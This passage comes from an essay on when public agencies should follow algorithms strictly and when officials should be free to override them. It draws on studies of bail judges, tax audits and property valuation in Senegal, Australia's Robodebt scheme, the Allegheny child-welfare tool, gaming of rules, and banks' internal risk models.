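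The method depends on extending the line correctly beyond the judges it passes through. When the researchers extended it only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the most favourable outcomes for the judges beyond that point, the main result hardly changed.

### Nine judges in ten

The judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points on average at their existing release rates. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges (standard error 6 points) did worse than the algorithm and 10 per cent did better. Their later version in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same shares.

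About 69 per cent of the judges did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. The estimate has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could easily be half or more than four fifths. Among the defendants whom the judges released, 15.9 per cent committed misconduct, compared with an estimated 14.7 per cent if the judges had released everyone, so the defendants they detained seem to have been, if anything, slightly safer than those they let go. Releasing everyone would still lead to more misconduct, about 15 cases for every 100 people arrested instead of about 13, because the judges released only 83 per cent of defendants.

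Angelova and colleagues considered whether the judges looked unskilled only because they were pursuing another aim. The results were similar when they counted only missed court dates, only new arrests, or only arrests for violence. When they weighted each kind of misconduct by its estimated cost to society, 91 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges who beat the algorithm on accuracy also tended to treat white and non-white defendants of equal risk more alike, so the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. A more complex machine-learned algorithm would have beaten 95 per cent of the judges.

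Other professions show a similar but not uniform pattern. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li in which hiring managers who overrode recommendations more often ended up with worse hires. They also cite a 2022 study by Finkelstein and colleagues in which doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less than other patients did. This may be because doctors know when a guideline does not fit.

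### What the better judges do differently

Of the characteristics tested, only a career in law enforcement distinguished the better judges from the others. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Years on the bench made no clear difference, nor did sex, race, political party, a law degree, having been a prosecutor, or how often a judge overrode the algorithm. With eight characteristics tested, there is roughly a one in three chance that at least one would pass the usual statistical threshold by luck, so the law enforcement finding needs confirmation elsewhere.

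The lack of any benefit from experience is consistent with Kahneman and Klein's view that skilled intuition requires adequate feedback. Like a parole board, a bail judge can get feedback only on the people she releases, and when one of them commits a new crime, the case generally goes to a different judge. She can therefore decide thousands of cases without learning which of her overrides were mistakes.

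The differences between judges still reflect more than luck. Angelova and colleagues split each judge's cases into an earlier and a later half. A judge whose earlier results predicted a misconduct rate one percentage point above the algorithm's was, on average, 0.69 points above it in the later half. A court could in principle use such records to decide who may override the algorithm, but the estimates for single judges are mostly too imprecise for that, so the researchers compare two groups. The "high-skill" group contains every judge whose estimated chance of being worse than the algorithm was below 90 per cent, so it probably includes some who were slightly worse. This group's misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the other group's was 3.5 points above it.

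High-skill and low-skill judges treated the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar scores, and gave similar extra weight to facts such as a defendant being on probation. The researchers then trained a separate model to imitate each group's decisions using only those inputs. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the original algorithm. High-skill judges did better than the model that imitated them, while low-skill judges did worse than theirs. The groups therefore seem to differ mainly in how they use information the algorithm doesn't have.

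The low-skill judges were more reluctant than the high-skill judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact is very informative about risk. They were also more willing than the high-skill judges to release defendants whom court staff had flagged with an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, which does predict misconduct. In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the high-skill judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and ability to pay, and less on race.

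Judges also reacted to cases that had nothing to do with the defendant in front of them. In the four shifts after hearing the case of someone arrested for a homicide, rape or similar crime while on release, low-skill judges released 5.6 percentage points fewer of the other defendants, while high-skill judges' release rate barely changed. The extra detentions fell mostly on people with low scores, and misconduct among those released did not noticeably fall. The effect had worn off by the fourth shift. A judge reacting this way might sincerely say that the algorithm underestimates the danger. Fear of blame may also contribute. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient recommendations alone increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases, and suggests that a recommendation changes what a judge risks by following it.

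Part of the better judges' advantage may come from the release conditions they set rather than from prediction. They were 9 percentage points more likely to require drug or alcohol treatment and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while the low-skill judges relied more on cash bail. If treatment prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders it for the right people will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better than the algorithm at judging risk. That would still be a good reason to keep her, because an algorithm that only recommends release or detention cannot set these conditions.

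### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The mid-Atlantic study compares judges who can see the algorithm's advice with the algorithm alone. It doesn't measure what the same judges would have done without the advice, which would require withholding the advice at random.

Researchers ran a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge at a first hearing chooses between setting cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signed promise to return. In a random half of cases, the judge received the Public Safety Assessment, which consists of risk scores and a recommendation derived from them by a fixed formula. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. They describe their results as an illustration of their method because the data are interim and cover only about 40 per cent of the trial's cases.

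The method relies on the random assignment. Suppose that each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and that the same number in each half would commit no crime if released. The judge releases 600 of these harmless defendants when she works without the scores and 620 when she has them. She therefore imposed bail unnecessarily on 20 fewer defendants when she had the scores. This holds however many harmless defendants there are, so the calculation doesn't require knowing which of the defendants given bail were harmless.

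Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not make the decisions measurably more accurate. The judge still went against it in roughly 30 per cent of cases, mostly by being more lenient. There was no sign that the judge disagreed in the right cases.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated what would have happened if the judge had always followed the formula. The trial had no group of defendants for whom the formula alone decided, so they could calculate only a range of possible results. Following the formula would have led to clearly more unnecessary bail than the judge imposed. If an unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested for a new crime, the judge's decisions were better overall. At lower weightings, the data don't show which was better. The formula was not clearly better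 at any weighting they tried. They also had Llama 3, an open-source language model, make recommendations from the same information, and these were also harsher than the judge's decisions.

The two studies measure different things, so this result need not contradict the mid-Atlantic one. Angelova and colleagues adjust the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they test only whether the algorithm ranks defendants well. Ben-Michael and colleagues test the recommendations as the judge received them, with the cut-off that the designers had chosen. An algorithm can rank people well and still produce bad recommendations if its cut-off is too strict. Suppose it recommends bail for everyone with a risk above 20 per cent. Someone with a risk of 30 per cent has a 70 per cent chance of being harmless. If imposing bail needlessly is as bad as releasing someone who does harm, a judge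 who releases that person against the recommendation improves the decision, even without any information beyond what the algorithm uses.

The mid-Atlantic judges may have been doing something similar. Fewer than a third of the defendants they released against the algorithm's advice committed misconduct, so by a simple count most of those overrides were right. The judges still did worse than the algorithm on the stricter test, because they could have released as many people with less misconduct by following the scores. An agency in this position might do better to keep the algorithm's ranking and let officials or the legislature debate the cut-off.

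### Choosing whom to audit in Senegal

A tax office cannot audit every firm, so someone has to guess which ones are evading the most tax. In Senegal, inspectors traditionally made this choice themselves. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had inspectors select half of the country's annual audit programme and used a transparent risk-scoring formula to select the other half.

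The audits that the algorithm selected uncovered 47 per cent less evasion than those the inspectors chose, and were less cost-effective. They also did not reduce corruption, which removes one common argument for taking the choice away from officials. A machine-learned algorithm would have increased the evasion detected only moderately.

Other versions of the paper report 89 per cent less evasion instead of 47. The higher figure appears in another 2025 abstract by Bachas and colleagues and in an earlier abstract of the World Bank paper. The lower figure seems to be the current one, since it appears in the World Bank's revised abstract and in *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026), a set of files whose calculations World Bank staff have checked. The abstracts give no reason for the change.

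Earlier drafts did not find this gap. Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2021) reported in *How to target enforcement at scale?* that inspectors and the algorithm uncovered equivalent rates of evasion, and that inspectors collected more in fines because they chose larger firms. A 2024 abstract by Brockmeyer also reported similar amounts of evasion. Because the estimates changed so much between drafts, they are weak evidence of how large the inspectors' advantage was. But no draft found that the algorithm detected more evasion than the inspectors did. If the inspectors' advantage came mostly from choosing larger firms, an agency could copy some of it by giving firm size more weight in the formula.

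Inspectors were also 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits that the algorithm had selected. They didn't need a formal right to override it, because they could put off its cases. They may have recognised that some cases were hopeless, or simply preferred their own. Such a preference could also have affected the evasion figures. *Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, the registered design of the experiment, explains that for one type of audit the researchers assigned the algorithm's cases to inspectors at random. Inspectors might search less thoroughly for evasion at firms they had not chosen, which would make the algorithm's choices seem worse than they were.

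### Valuing property in Dakar

Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) also worked with Senegal's tax administration, but found the opposite in *Discretion versus algorithms*. The country taxes property on its annual rental value, but most rental agreements in Dakar are informal and the government has no systematic record of prices. Officials used to visit each building and estimate its value. During a new property census between 2021 and 2023, the researchers randomly divided 94 neighbourhoods with over 41,600 properties into two groups. In the first, officials valued properties by their own judgement. In the second, officials recorded each building's characteristics on a tablet, and an algorithm combined these with satellite images to calculate the value. The researchers also valued properties in the second group with another algorithm, which used only location and built area and needed no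 input from officials.

They judged all three methods against certified real-estate assessors' valuations of 2,289 properties. Compared with the officials' own estimates, the algorithm that used the officials' data reduced the average gap from the assessors' values by 45 per cent, and the algorithm that used no data from officials reduced it by 56 per cent.

The officials' errors were also unfair. The identity of the visiting official explained 34 per cent of the variation in the gap, so owners of similar buildings could face quite different bills. Officials undervalued expensive properties most. The tax code implies an effective rate of 8.6 per cent for the most valuable fifth of properties, but the officials' valuations produced a rate of 1.7 per cent, less than half the rate on the cheapest fifth. The fully automatic method raised the rate on the most valuable fifth to 6.6 per cent.

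The evidence suggests that officials erred out of ignorance rather than because of bribes. When the researchers showed them photographs of properties, with no owner present and nothing to gain, the officials still undervalued the expensive ones, as they did in the field. They also valued the same property 31 per cent lower when the researchers described the owner as retired, which people in Dakar associate with being vulnerable. Knebelmann and colleagues conclude that more training, practice or better screening of officials would not have helped much.

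The algorithm did better with less information because officials in the field entered some of the buildings' characteristics wrongly, and these mistakes outweighed the benefit of the extra detail. In the calibration data, the version that used those characteristics had fitted the assessors' values more closely. An agency therefore cannot assume that an official's role is harmless just because the formula makes the final calculation. This finding does not show that overrides would have done harm, since the officials in this group could not override the result.

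The officials did better with the cheapest properties, which they were less likely than the algorithm to overvalue. They came much closer to the algorithm's accuracy when they had met the owner or when the building was rented, presumably because somebody told them the rent. If the government particularly wants to avoid overcharging people with little property, Knebelmann and colleagues recommend leaving the lowest-value fifth to officials and using the fully automatic method for the rest.

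### Why the two experiments disagree

The Senegal experiments differ in several ways at once, so nobody can say exactly how much each difference contributed.

| | Choosing firms to audit | Valuing property |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the algorithm | A risk score following international practice | 4,916 valuations by certified assessors |
| Officials | Highly skilled tax inspectors | Field staff with limited knowledge of prices |
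| What officials can learn afterwards | What their audits uncover | Seldom the true rental value |
| Better results | Inspectors | Algorithm |

The two algorithms differ most clearly in the quality of their data. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that the designers of the audit algorithm had no measure of evasion to fit it to. The designers relied instead on general ideas about which firms are suspicious, and nobody could check beforehand whether those ideas held in Senegal. The property algorithm, by contrast, was trained on thousands of examples of what it had to predict.

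Those examples came from assessors who had more training and higher pay than the census officials. The government would have used assessors everywhere if it could have afforded to. So the property experiment compares officials who knew little about prices with a formula that imitates assessors who knew a good deal. It shows that an agency can spread expert judgement cheaply by turning it into a rule, as the Hurricane Center did when it added a trusted model to its consensus formulas, but not that the formula is better than the experts. The assessors' values also served as the benchmark, which could favour an algorithm fitted to them. To guard against this, the researchers tested the algorithms on properties they had not used for fitting, and refitted the algorithms to values from their own surveys. The algorithms still did better than the officials.

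Officials' private information probably matters as well. An inspector may know that a firm's warehouse is always full although it declares few sales, or that its accountant has been in trouble before. A formula based on tax returns and customs records would miss such facts. By contrast, the rental value of an ordinary building depends mostly on its location and size, which a satellite image can show. In Dakar, officials came closest to matching the algorithm when they could learn something the image could not show, such as a tenant's rent.

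The two tasks also offer different chances to learn. An inspector who audits a firm finds out fairly soon whether her suspicion was justified, though not what the firms she passed over were hiding. When a property official values a building, she has no later record to check the value against, because most rents go unreported. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, we would expect the inspector to acquire some skill and the property official very little. Bail judges are closer to the property official in this respect.

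Italian data suggest that the inspectors' advantage depends a good deal on the algorithm's lack of good records. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues trained an algorithm on Italy's full records of tax returns and audits of sole proprietors. They calculate that replacing the least promising tenth of audits with ones the algorithm selected, while keeping the officials' other choices, would raise detected evasion by as much as 38 per cent. The estimate uses past audits and no tax office had to carry out the new ones, so inspectors could not affect it by ignoring the algorithm's selections. Senegal could test its own inspectors more fairly by auditing a random sample of firms every year, fitting an algorithm to the results, and then repeating the experiment.

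## How strict adherence fails

An agency that requires strict adherence must follow a formula even when it is badly wrong, or when people have learned how it works and changed what they report. The bail and property studies favor strict adherence because most of the officials did worse than a formula would have. But the formulas in those studies worked more or less as their designers intended, and the people being judged had little opportunity to adapt to them.

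### The Robodebt calculation

Many Australian benefits depend on what the recipient earned in each fortnight. In 2015 the government began a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find overpayments dating back to the 2010–11 financial year by comparing the incomes that recipients had reported with tax office data. The scheme relied on *income averaging*, which spreads a person's earnings for the year evenly over the fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, found that the results were inaccurate and that the method broke the law on how to calculate income.

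A simplified benefit shows the error. Suppose it pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A student works for 13 fortnights of the year at A$1,200 a fortnight and claims nothing. In the other 13 fortnights she earns nothing and correctly receives A$500 each time. Her earnings for the year are A$15,600, which averages out at A$600 a fortnight. Someone who earns A$600 is entitled to

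500 − 0.5 × (600 − 100) = A$250.

The calculation therefore treats half of every payment she received as an overpayment, so she appears to owe 13 × 250 = A$3,250 when she owes nothing. The same averaged income would have entitled her to A$250 in each fortnight she worked, which would cancel the debt, but she gets no credit for those fortnights because she made no claim in them.

This is misspecification, because the error remains even when the tax office's total is correct to the dollar. A total of A$15,600 also fits someone who earned A$600 every fortnight, claimed benefits for half the year and hid the earnings, and that person really would owe A$3,250. Payslips can show which case applies.

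Compliance officers used to look for such evidence when they manually reviewed about 20,000 files a year, according to the Royal Commission report quoted in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). Robodebt removed most of this investigation. Recipients had to find payslips that could be five years old, and if they did not, the system used the averaged figure. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Commission, explains in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* that averaging assumes stable earnings all year. This is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, especially students, because the academic and tax years do not coincide. The method was therefore least reliable for people who moved in and out of work, many of whom needed benefits for that reason.

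### What became of the objections

Public criticism was heavy by the end of 2016, but the government kept the scheme until November 2019, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, a government statement, says ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community organisations and legal experts for almost five years, and ended the scheme only after the Federal Court found it unlawful. The statement came from those ministers' political rivals, but the Commission's own findings support much of it. Its report traces how concerns about the scheme's legality were "put to one side" when the cabinet adopted it. It also examines the lawyers, the appeals tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner, any of whom might have stopped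 the scheme but did not or could not. The Commission also found that one minister, Alan Tudge, used the media to discourage criticism, the Goulburn Post reports.

The Commission's recommendations suggest where doubts were not passed on or acted on. It recommended that managers consult front-line staff when designing a programme, and review and respond to their later feedback. It also recommended that departments record their reasons for leaving legal advice in draft, and tell senior officials about significant tribunal rulings.

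Between July 2015 and November 2019 the government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds robodebt scheme cruel and crude*. The New Daily (2023) reports that it recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging. It therefore had to return what people had paid, but it could not undo the rest of the harm. In a passage that LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* reproduces, Holmes describes families who received a debt notice at Christmas, young people driven to despair, and an account of a young man's suicide.

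Strict adherence explains only part of this, because ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time and used their discretion to continue it. The damage from strict adherence came at lower levels. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission as saying that the automated system had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action". An officer with the authority to cancel debts based only on an average could have protected people while her superiors argued about the law. Checking a few payslips was enough to show that a debt was false, so she would not have needed exceptional judgement.

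### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, had more freedom when their algorithm went wrong. They answer a hotline for reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records about the family to predict how likely the child is to enter care or be the subject of another report. The tool displays a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of entering care is in the top three bands, it also displays a "mandatory" flag, and staff need a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

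The county later discovered that a fault had made some database queries return zeros, so the tool had displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores for 11,802 reports made up to the end of 2017 and compared them with what staff had seen and done. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the flag. Researchers could hardly have introduced such errors deliberately in real cases.

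Staff investigated 66 per cent of all reports with the flag and 57 per cent of those flagged by mistake. They did better when the tool underestimated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others. When they investigated, the county opened a case for more than half of the underestimated reports and only 15 per cent of the rest. Staff were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have had the flag whatever score the tool displayed, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

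Staff were quite good at catching missed dangers but much worse at dismissing false alarms. They investigated 57 per cent of the wrongly flagged reports, well above the overall rate of about 45 per cent. For scores below the highest, they showed little sign of noticing that a score was too high. This may be partly because only a decision not to investigate needed a supervisor's approval. Staff may also have considered a needless visit less serious than a missed case of abuse, in which case leaning towards investigation was reasonable.

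The study measures error against the tool's corrected score, which is only a prediction. The corrected score also reflects some facts that changed as cases developed, such as who the suspected abuser was, so some of the staff's apparent foresight could come from information the county recorded later. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered less than the fault.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest two reasons for the result. Staff could still open the original records, where the family's history was correct, and they had learned to read those records before the tool existed. The study covers only the tool's first 17 months, and the researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well. Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues (2021) give some reason to worry in *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector*. After eight months observing another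 American child-welfare agency, which used different algorithms, they concluded that relying too much on algorithms can harm staff discretion.

In a later study of the Allegheny tool, published in 2022, Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues examined four years of decisions. They reported that following the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 per cent gap between the investigation rates for Black and white children, and that the staff's own decisions reduced it to 9 per cent. This shows that staff kept departing from the scores in a consistent way, but it does not show that they could still recognise a faulty score.

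### How people game a rule

The faults in Robodebt and the Allegheny tool would have done the same harm even if nobody outside the agencies had known how the calculations worked. But people can game a rule only if they know or guess it.

Suppose the flood agency offers a grant for flood barriers to every household whose last flood was at least 50 centimetres deep. It has 100 households on its list, with depths spread evenly from 0 to 100 centimetres. If everyone reports honestly, the grant goes to the 50 households the agency intends to help.

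The grant is worth 10 units to a household. Exaggerating the flood's depth costs 1 unit for every 2 centimetres, in faked evidence and the risk of a fine, so a household can gain by exaggerating if it is less than 20 centimetres short of the 50 needed to qualify. Households with floods of 30 to 50 centimetres now report 50, although the floods are no deeper than before. The agency pays 70 grants, 20 of them to households that should not qualify.

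If every household behaved like this, the agency could fix its rule by raising the threshold to 70 centimetres. Households with floods of at least 50 centimetres would exaggerate just enough to qualify, and the others would not find it worthwhile. But suppose half the households at every depth refuse to lie.

| Threshold | Grants to households that should not qualify | Deserving households that miss out | Total mistakes |
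|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cm | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 60 cm | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 70 cm | 0 | 10 | 10 |

If the agency raises the threshold, it awards fewer undeserved grants but turns away more honest households. It can't eliminate these mistakes, because a report now reflects both how deep the water was and how willing the household is to lie. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who wrote in 1975 that a pattern in the data tends to break down once somebody uses it to control what people do.

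A smaller grant reduces the mistakes. If it is worth only 5 units, nobody exaggerates by more than 10 centimetres, and at a threshold of 50 the agency makes 5 mistakes instead of 10. But households that really need barriers get half as much help.

### Committing to use less of the data

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, work out how far an agency should go in this direction. Their agency wants to match a payment to some true characteristic of a person, *h*, but it sees only a reported figure,

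*x* = *h* + *mbg*,

where *b* is the weight that the payment rule puts on the report, *g* is the person's ability to game it, and *m* is the manipulability of the data, meaning how easily people in general can change them. The payment is *bx* plus a constant, and the agency's loss is the squared gap between the payment and *h*. People exaggerate more when the rule puts more weight on what they report.

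Suppose that *h* and *g* are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, that *m* is also 1, and that the agency sets the constant as well as it can. The expected loss is then

(1 − *b*)² + *b*⁴.

The first term is the cost of responding too little to real differences between people, and the second is the cost of gaming.

| How the agency sets the weight | Weight *b* | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the reports | 0 | 1 |
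| It uses data from before the rule existed | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps re-estimating until the weight settles | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| It commits to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

An inexperienced agency gives reports full weight because they were accurate before there was a rule, when nobody had a reason to exaggerate. People then start to exaggerate, and the agency's payments end up no better than if it had ignored the reports. If the agency collects new data and re-estimates, the best weight given people's current behavior is 1/(1 + *b*²), where *b* is the weight in use. People respond to the new weight, the agency estimates again, and the process can settle at 0.68, where the estimate equals the weight already in use.

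An agency that can commit to a weight should choose an even lower one. A weight of 0.68 makes the best use of the reports as they are, so lowering it slightly adds almost no loss, and it also reduces gaming, which makes the reports more informative. Moving from 0.68 to 0.59 cuts the loss from poor information by about 0.06 and raises the loss from underusing the reports by about 0.03.

Keeping to 0.59 is then difficult, because once people exaggerate less, the best weight for their reports is 0.74. An official who is free to make the best decision in each case would use that higher weight, and people who expected her to do so would go back to exaggerating. Frankel and Kartik's result therefore supports strict adherence, but to a rule that the agency has deliberately made less sensitive to the data. Discretion helps against gaming mainly when the official can see something that people can't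 easily fake, such as the silt line a flood leaves on a wall.

In this example, commitment reduces the loss by only 9 per cent compared with re-estimating. As long as *h* and *g* are unrelated, the best weight is never less than about 79 per cent of the one that re-estimating produces, however manipulable the data. Commitment can help much more when the people with the lowest *h* are the best at gaming, as when sellers of poor products are the most willing to buy fake reviews. The advice can reverse if the agency values the ability to game. For example, a college may want students who are good at preparing for tests because that skill could help them in later courses. Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules and do not count the effort or money people spend on manipulation.

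### Banks that estimate their own risk

The effects of strict adherence have been measured in banking regulation. Regulators require banks to fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, known as capital, which absorbs losses before depositors or taxpayers do. Under the older international rules, every loan in a broad category required the same share of capital, so a bank could earn more by choosing the riskier loans within a category. The Basel II agreement, which took effect in 2007, let banks use their own models instead. These models estimate the probability that a borrower will default within a year, and a lower estimate reduces the capital the bank needs. Supervisors had to approve each model, but its estimates then fed directly into the capital requirement.

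In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) studied 1,603 German banks. Forty-five of them, mostly the largest, adopted the model-based approach, moving their loans to it one portfolio at a time as supervisors approved the models. For several years, each of these banks therefore estimated default risk both for loans where the estimate affected its capital requirement and for loans where it did not.

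Many firms also borrowed from two of these banks at once. The probability that a firm will default doesn't depend on which bank estimates it, so both banks should have reached similar estimates. For the same firm in the same year, the estimate was 22 to 29 per cent lower where it affected the bank's capital requirement. At a typical level of risk, this reduced the requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 per cent.

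| Corporate loans, 2008–2012 | Estimate affects capital | Estimate does not affect capital |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimated chance of default | 1.8% | 2.6% |
| Actual default rate, range over the years | 2.1–3.0% | 1.9–2.6% |
| Average interest rate | 8.8% | 7.9% |

Behn and colleagues roughly estimate that the banks would have needed €34.7 billion (76 per cent) more capital for these loans if regulators had used actual default rates.

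The pattern of underestimation suggests that it was deliberate. A recession that surprised models built on past data would not easily explain why the gap lasted into the recovery, or why estimates for the other loans did not have the same downward bias. The banks also charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they underestimated, which suggests that they knew those loans were riskier. Underestimation was greatest at banks short of capital, which had the most to gain from it, and for safe-looking firms, where a small cut in the estimate saves the most capital.

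The bias does not look like simple lying either, because a bank's estimate for an existing loan did not fall when the bank moved that loan to the new approach. Instead, the bias was larger for loans granted in the year after the reform than for those granted in the year before, by about 0.8 percentage points in 2009 and 1 point in 2010. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, since the models became less accurate once capital depended on them. The approved models were better than the others at distinguishing borrowers who would default from those who would not, but they set the general level of risk too low. A supervisor who tested only how well the models ranked borrowers would have missed this.

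Behn and colleagues favour simpler rules that leave banks less freedom, rather than authority for regulators to override models they doubt. Their reason is that underestimation was worse under a version of the approach that let banks estimate more of the inputs themselves. They do not claim that the reform did more harm than good overall, because they did not weigh the missing capital against benefits such as a possible improvement in who gets credit.

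### Choosing a model for its answer

The German banks could influence their requirements because they designed the models. A public agency can likewise influence its own decisions by designing the model it follows, and strict adherence to the model's recommendations does not prevent this.

Suppose the true chance of a flood is 12 per cent, slightly above the break-even chance of 10 per cent, so the river town should evacuate. The agency has five models, each with an independent 30 per cent chance of putting the risk below 10 per cent by mistake. If the agency chooses one of them in advance, it wrongly keeps people at home 30 per cent of the time. If it looks at all five forecasts first, and its director wants no disruption that week, the chance that at least one model supports him is

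1 − 0.7⁵ = 83 per cent.

Real models share data and assumptions, so their errors overlap and the true figure would be lower. But the director's advantage grows with every model he can consult, and he doesn't have to change any of them.

The official on duty then receives a single recommendation, to stay, and must follow it. An inquiry will find from her log that she followed the model. But the agency has moved discretion from her to whoever chose the model, and that choice may look like a technical matter that needs no explanation.

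An agency can end up with a convenient model without anyone intending to deceive. The government adopted Robodebt as a budget measure because of projected savings that the Commission's report describes as unreal. A method that creates false debts appears to save more than an accurate one, so officials who compare methods by projected savings will tend to choose the faulty method. This does not show that anyone picked averaging because it overstated debts. The Commission still recommends that departments document the sources and assumptions behind such estimates and give them to the finance department to test.

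### Correcting a rule once for everyone

Someone can accept all these failures and still prefer strict adherence, because one correction to a faulty rule improves every later decision, whereas an agency has to deal with bad judgement one official at a time. Robodebt partly supports this argument. The false debts all came from one calculation, so the government could identify and cancel them together. Nobody could do the same for the defendants whom mid-Atlantic bail judges detained without good reason.

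Whether the argument succeeds depends on how quickly someone corrects the fault. Suppose an agency decides 1,000 cases a month. Its officials make 80 mistakes a month if left to themselves, while a rule makes 20 when it works and 300 when it has a fault. Over five years the officials make 4,800 mistakes. If the fault lasts for *t* months, the rule makes

300*t* + 20 × (60 − *t*),

which is fewer than 4,800 only if *t* is less than about 13 months. Robodebt ran for more than four years, and for almost three of them after heavy public criticism had begun.

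Faults can last so long partly because strict adherence produces little evidence against the rule. Every Robodebt recipient who paid looked like a successful recovery, even those who paid out of fear or because they lacked the old payslips to dispute the debt. If officers had been able to cancel debts, a rising count of cancellations might have alerted their managers much sooner.

However, overrides do not reliably produce such a warning. The Allegheny staff seem to have compensated for wrong scores without discovering the cause. De-Arteaga and colleagues think the staff might have noticed the fault if the tool had displayed the inputs behind each score, though staff might equally have trusted those inputs and stopped consulting the original records. Staff who quietly correct individual cases protect the people concerned but can also make a faulty tool look better than it is.

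A single correction also does little to prevent gaming, because people respond to the corrected rule as they did to the old one. Even if Frankel and Kartik's agency re-estimates the weight it puts on the reports until that weight stops changing, the reports will still contain exaggeration.

Publishing a rule makes its faults easier to find, but can also make it easier to game. The Commission recommends that departments make their business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. For Robodebt this would have carried little risk, since recipients could not easily change the annual earnings in the tax office's records, and an outside expert could have quickly found the flaw in averaging. If the flood agency publishes its 50-centimetre threshold, however, households will know how much they need to exaggerate to meet it.

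## How discretion is bent

An official who may override the 50-centimetre rule can refuse a grant to a household that has plainly exaggerated its flood, but she can also refuse one to a household she dislikes and give the same explanation. If she says "I do not trust the model here", she may have seen a real fault, be mistaken, or be hiding favouritism, fear or political motives, and her employer cannot tell which from that statement alone.

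### Two officials with the same excuse

Suppose the agency's model recommends keeping people at home on 200 nights of high water. The river floods on 5 per cent of these nights, as the model forecasts. On 20 of the 200 nights, though, the model doesn't account for something that a person standing on the levee can see, and the river floods on 25 per cent of those 20. An honest official orders an evacuation on those 20 nights and writes in the log that the model could not be trusted. A biased official, who wants to look vigilant, orders evacuations when reporters are in town, whatever the state of the levee, and writes the same reason in the log.

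Economists call this a *signalling problem* because one person knows something about herself that another must infer from her actions. If the biased official evacuates on 80 nights, others can tell he is biased from the number alone. If he understands this, he will evacuate only on the 20 nights when he gains most, and so will override as often as the unbiased official.

| Official | Overrides in 200 nights | Expected floods on those nights |
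|---|---|---|
| Honest, sees real faults | 20 | 5 |
| Biased and careless | 80 | 4 |
| Biased and careful | 20 | 1 |
| Sincere but mistaken | 20 | 1 |

One dry night is weak evidence about the official, as it was about the two flood models. It lowers the probability that she is honest only from 50 to 44 per cent. Twenty overrides are much more informative. An agency that trusts any official with at least three floods among their 20 overrides will wrongly distrust an honest official about 9 per cent of the time and wrongly trust a careful biased one about 8 per cent of the time. But an official with two serious warnings a year would need a century to make 20 overrides at this rate. The mid-Atlantic bail judges made more than 100 overrides each, on average, in three and a half years, but more than half of those were detentions, and nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if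 released.

Even a long record of overrides does not show an official's motives. A sincere but mistaken official will have the same record as a careful biased one, because the nights they choose are unrelated to the river's behaviour. An official who makes ten overrides because of real faults and ten on pretexts can expect three floods and will usually pass the test. To distinguish favouritism from error, the agency also needs to know who gained from the overrides.

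### Buyers and their friends

Researchers can sometimes find this out in public procurement, where public bodies buy goods, services and building works, because company registers name the people behind the winning firms. An open auction works much like strict adherence: any qualified firm may bid, and the bids largely determine the winner. Auctions are slow and costly to run, so many countries let buyers choose which firms to invite when a contract is below a set value. If nobody could adjust a contract's value, contracts just below the threshold would differ from those just above it only in how much discretion the buyer had.

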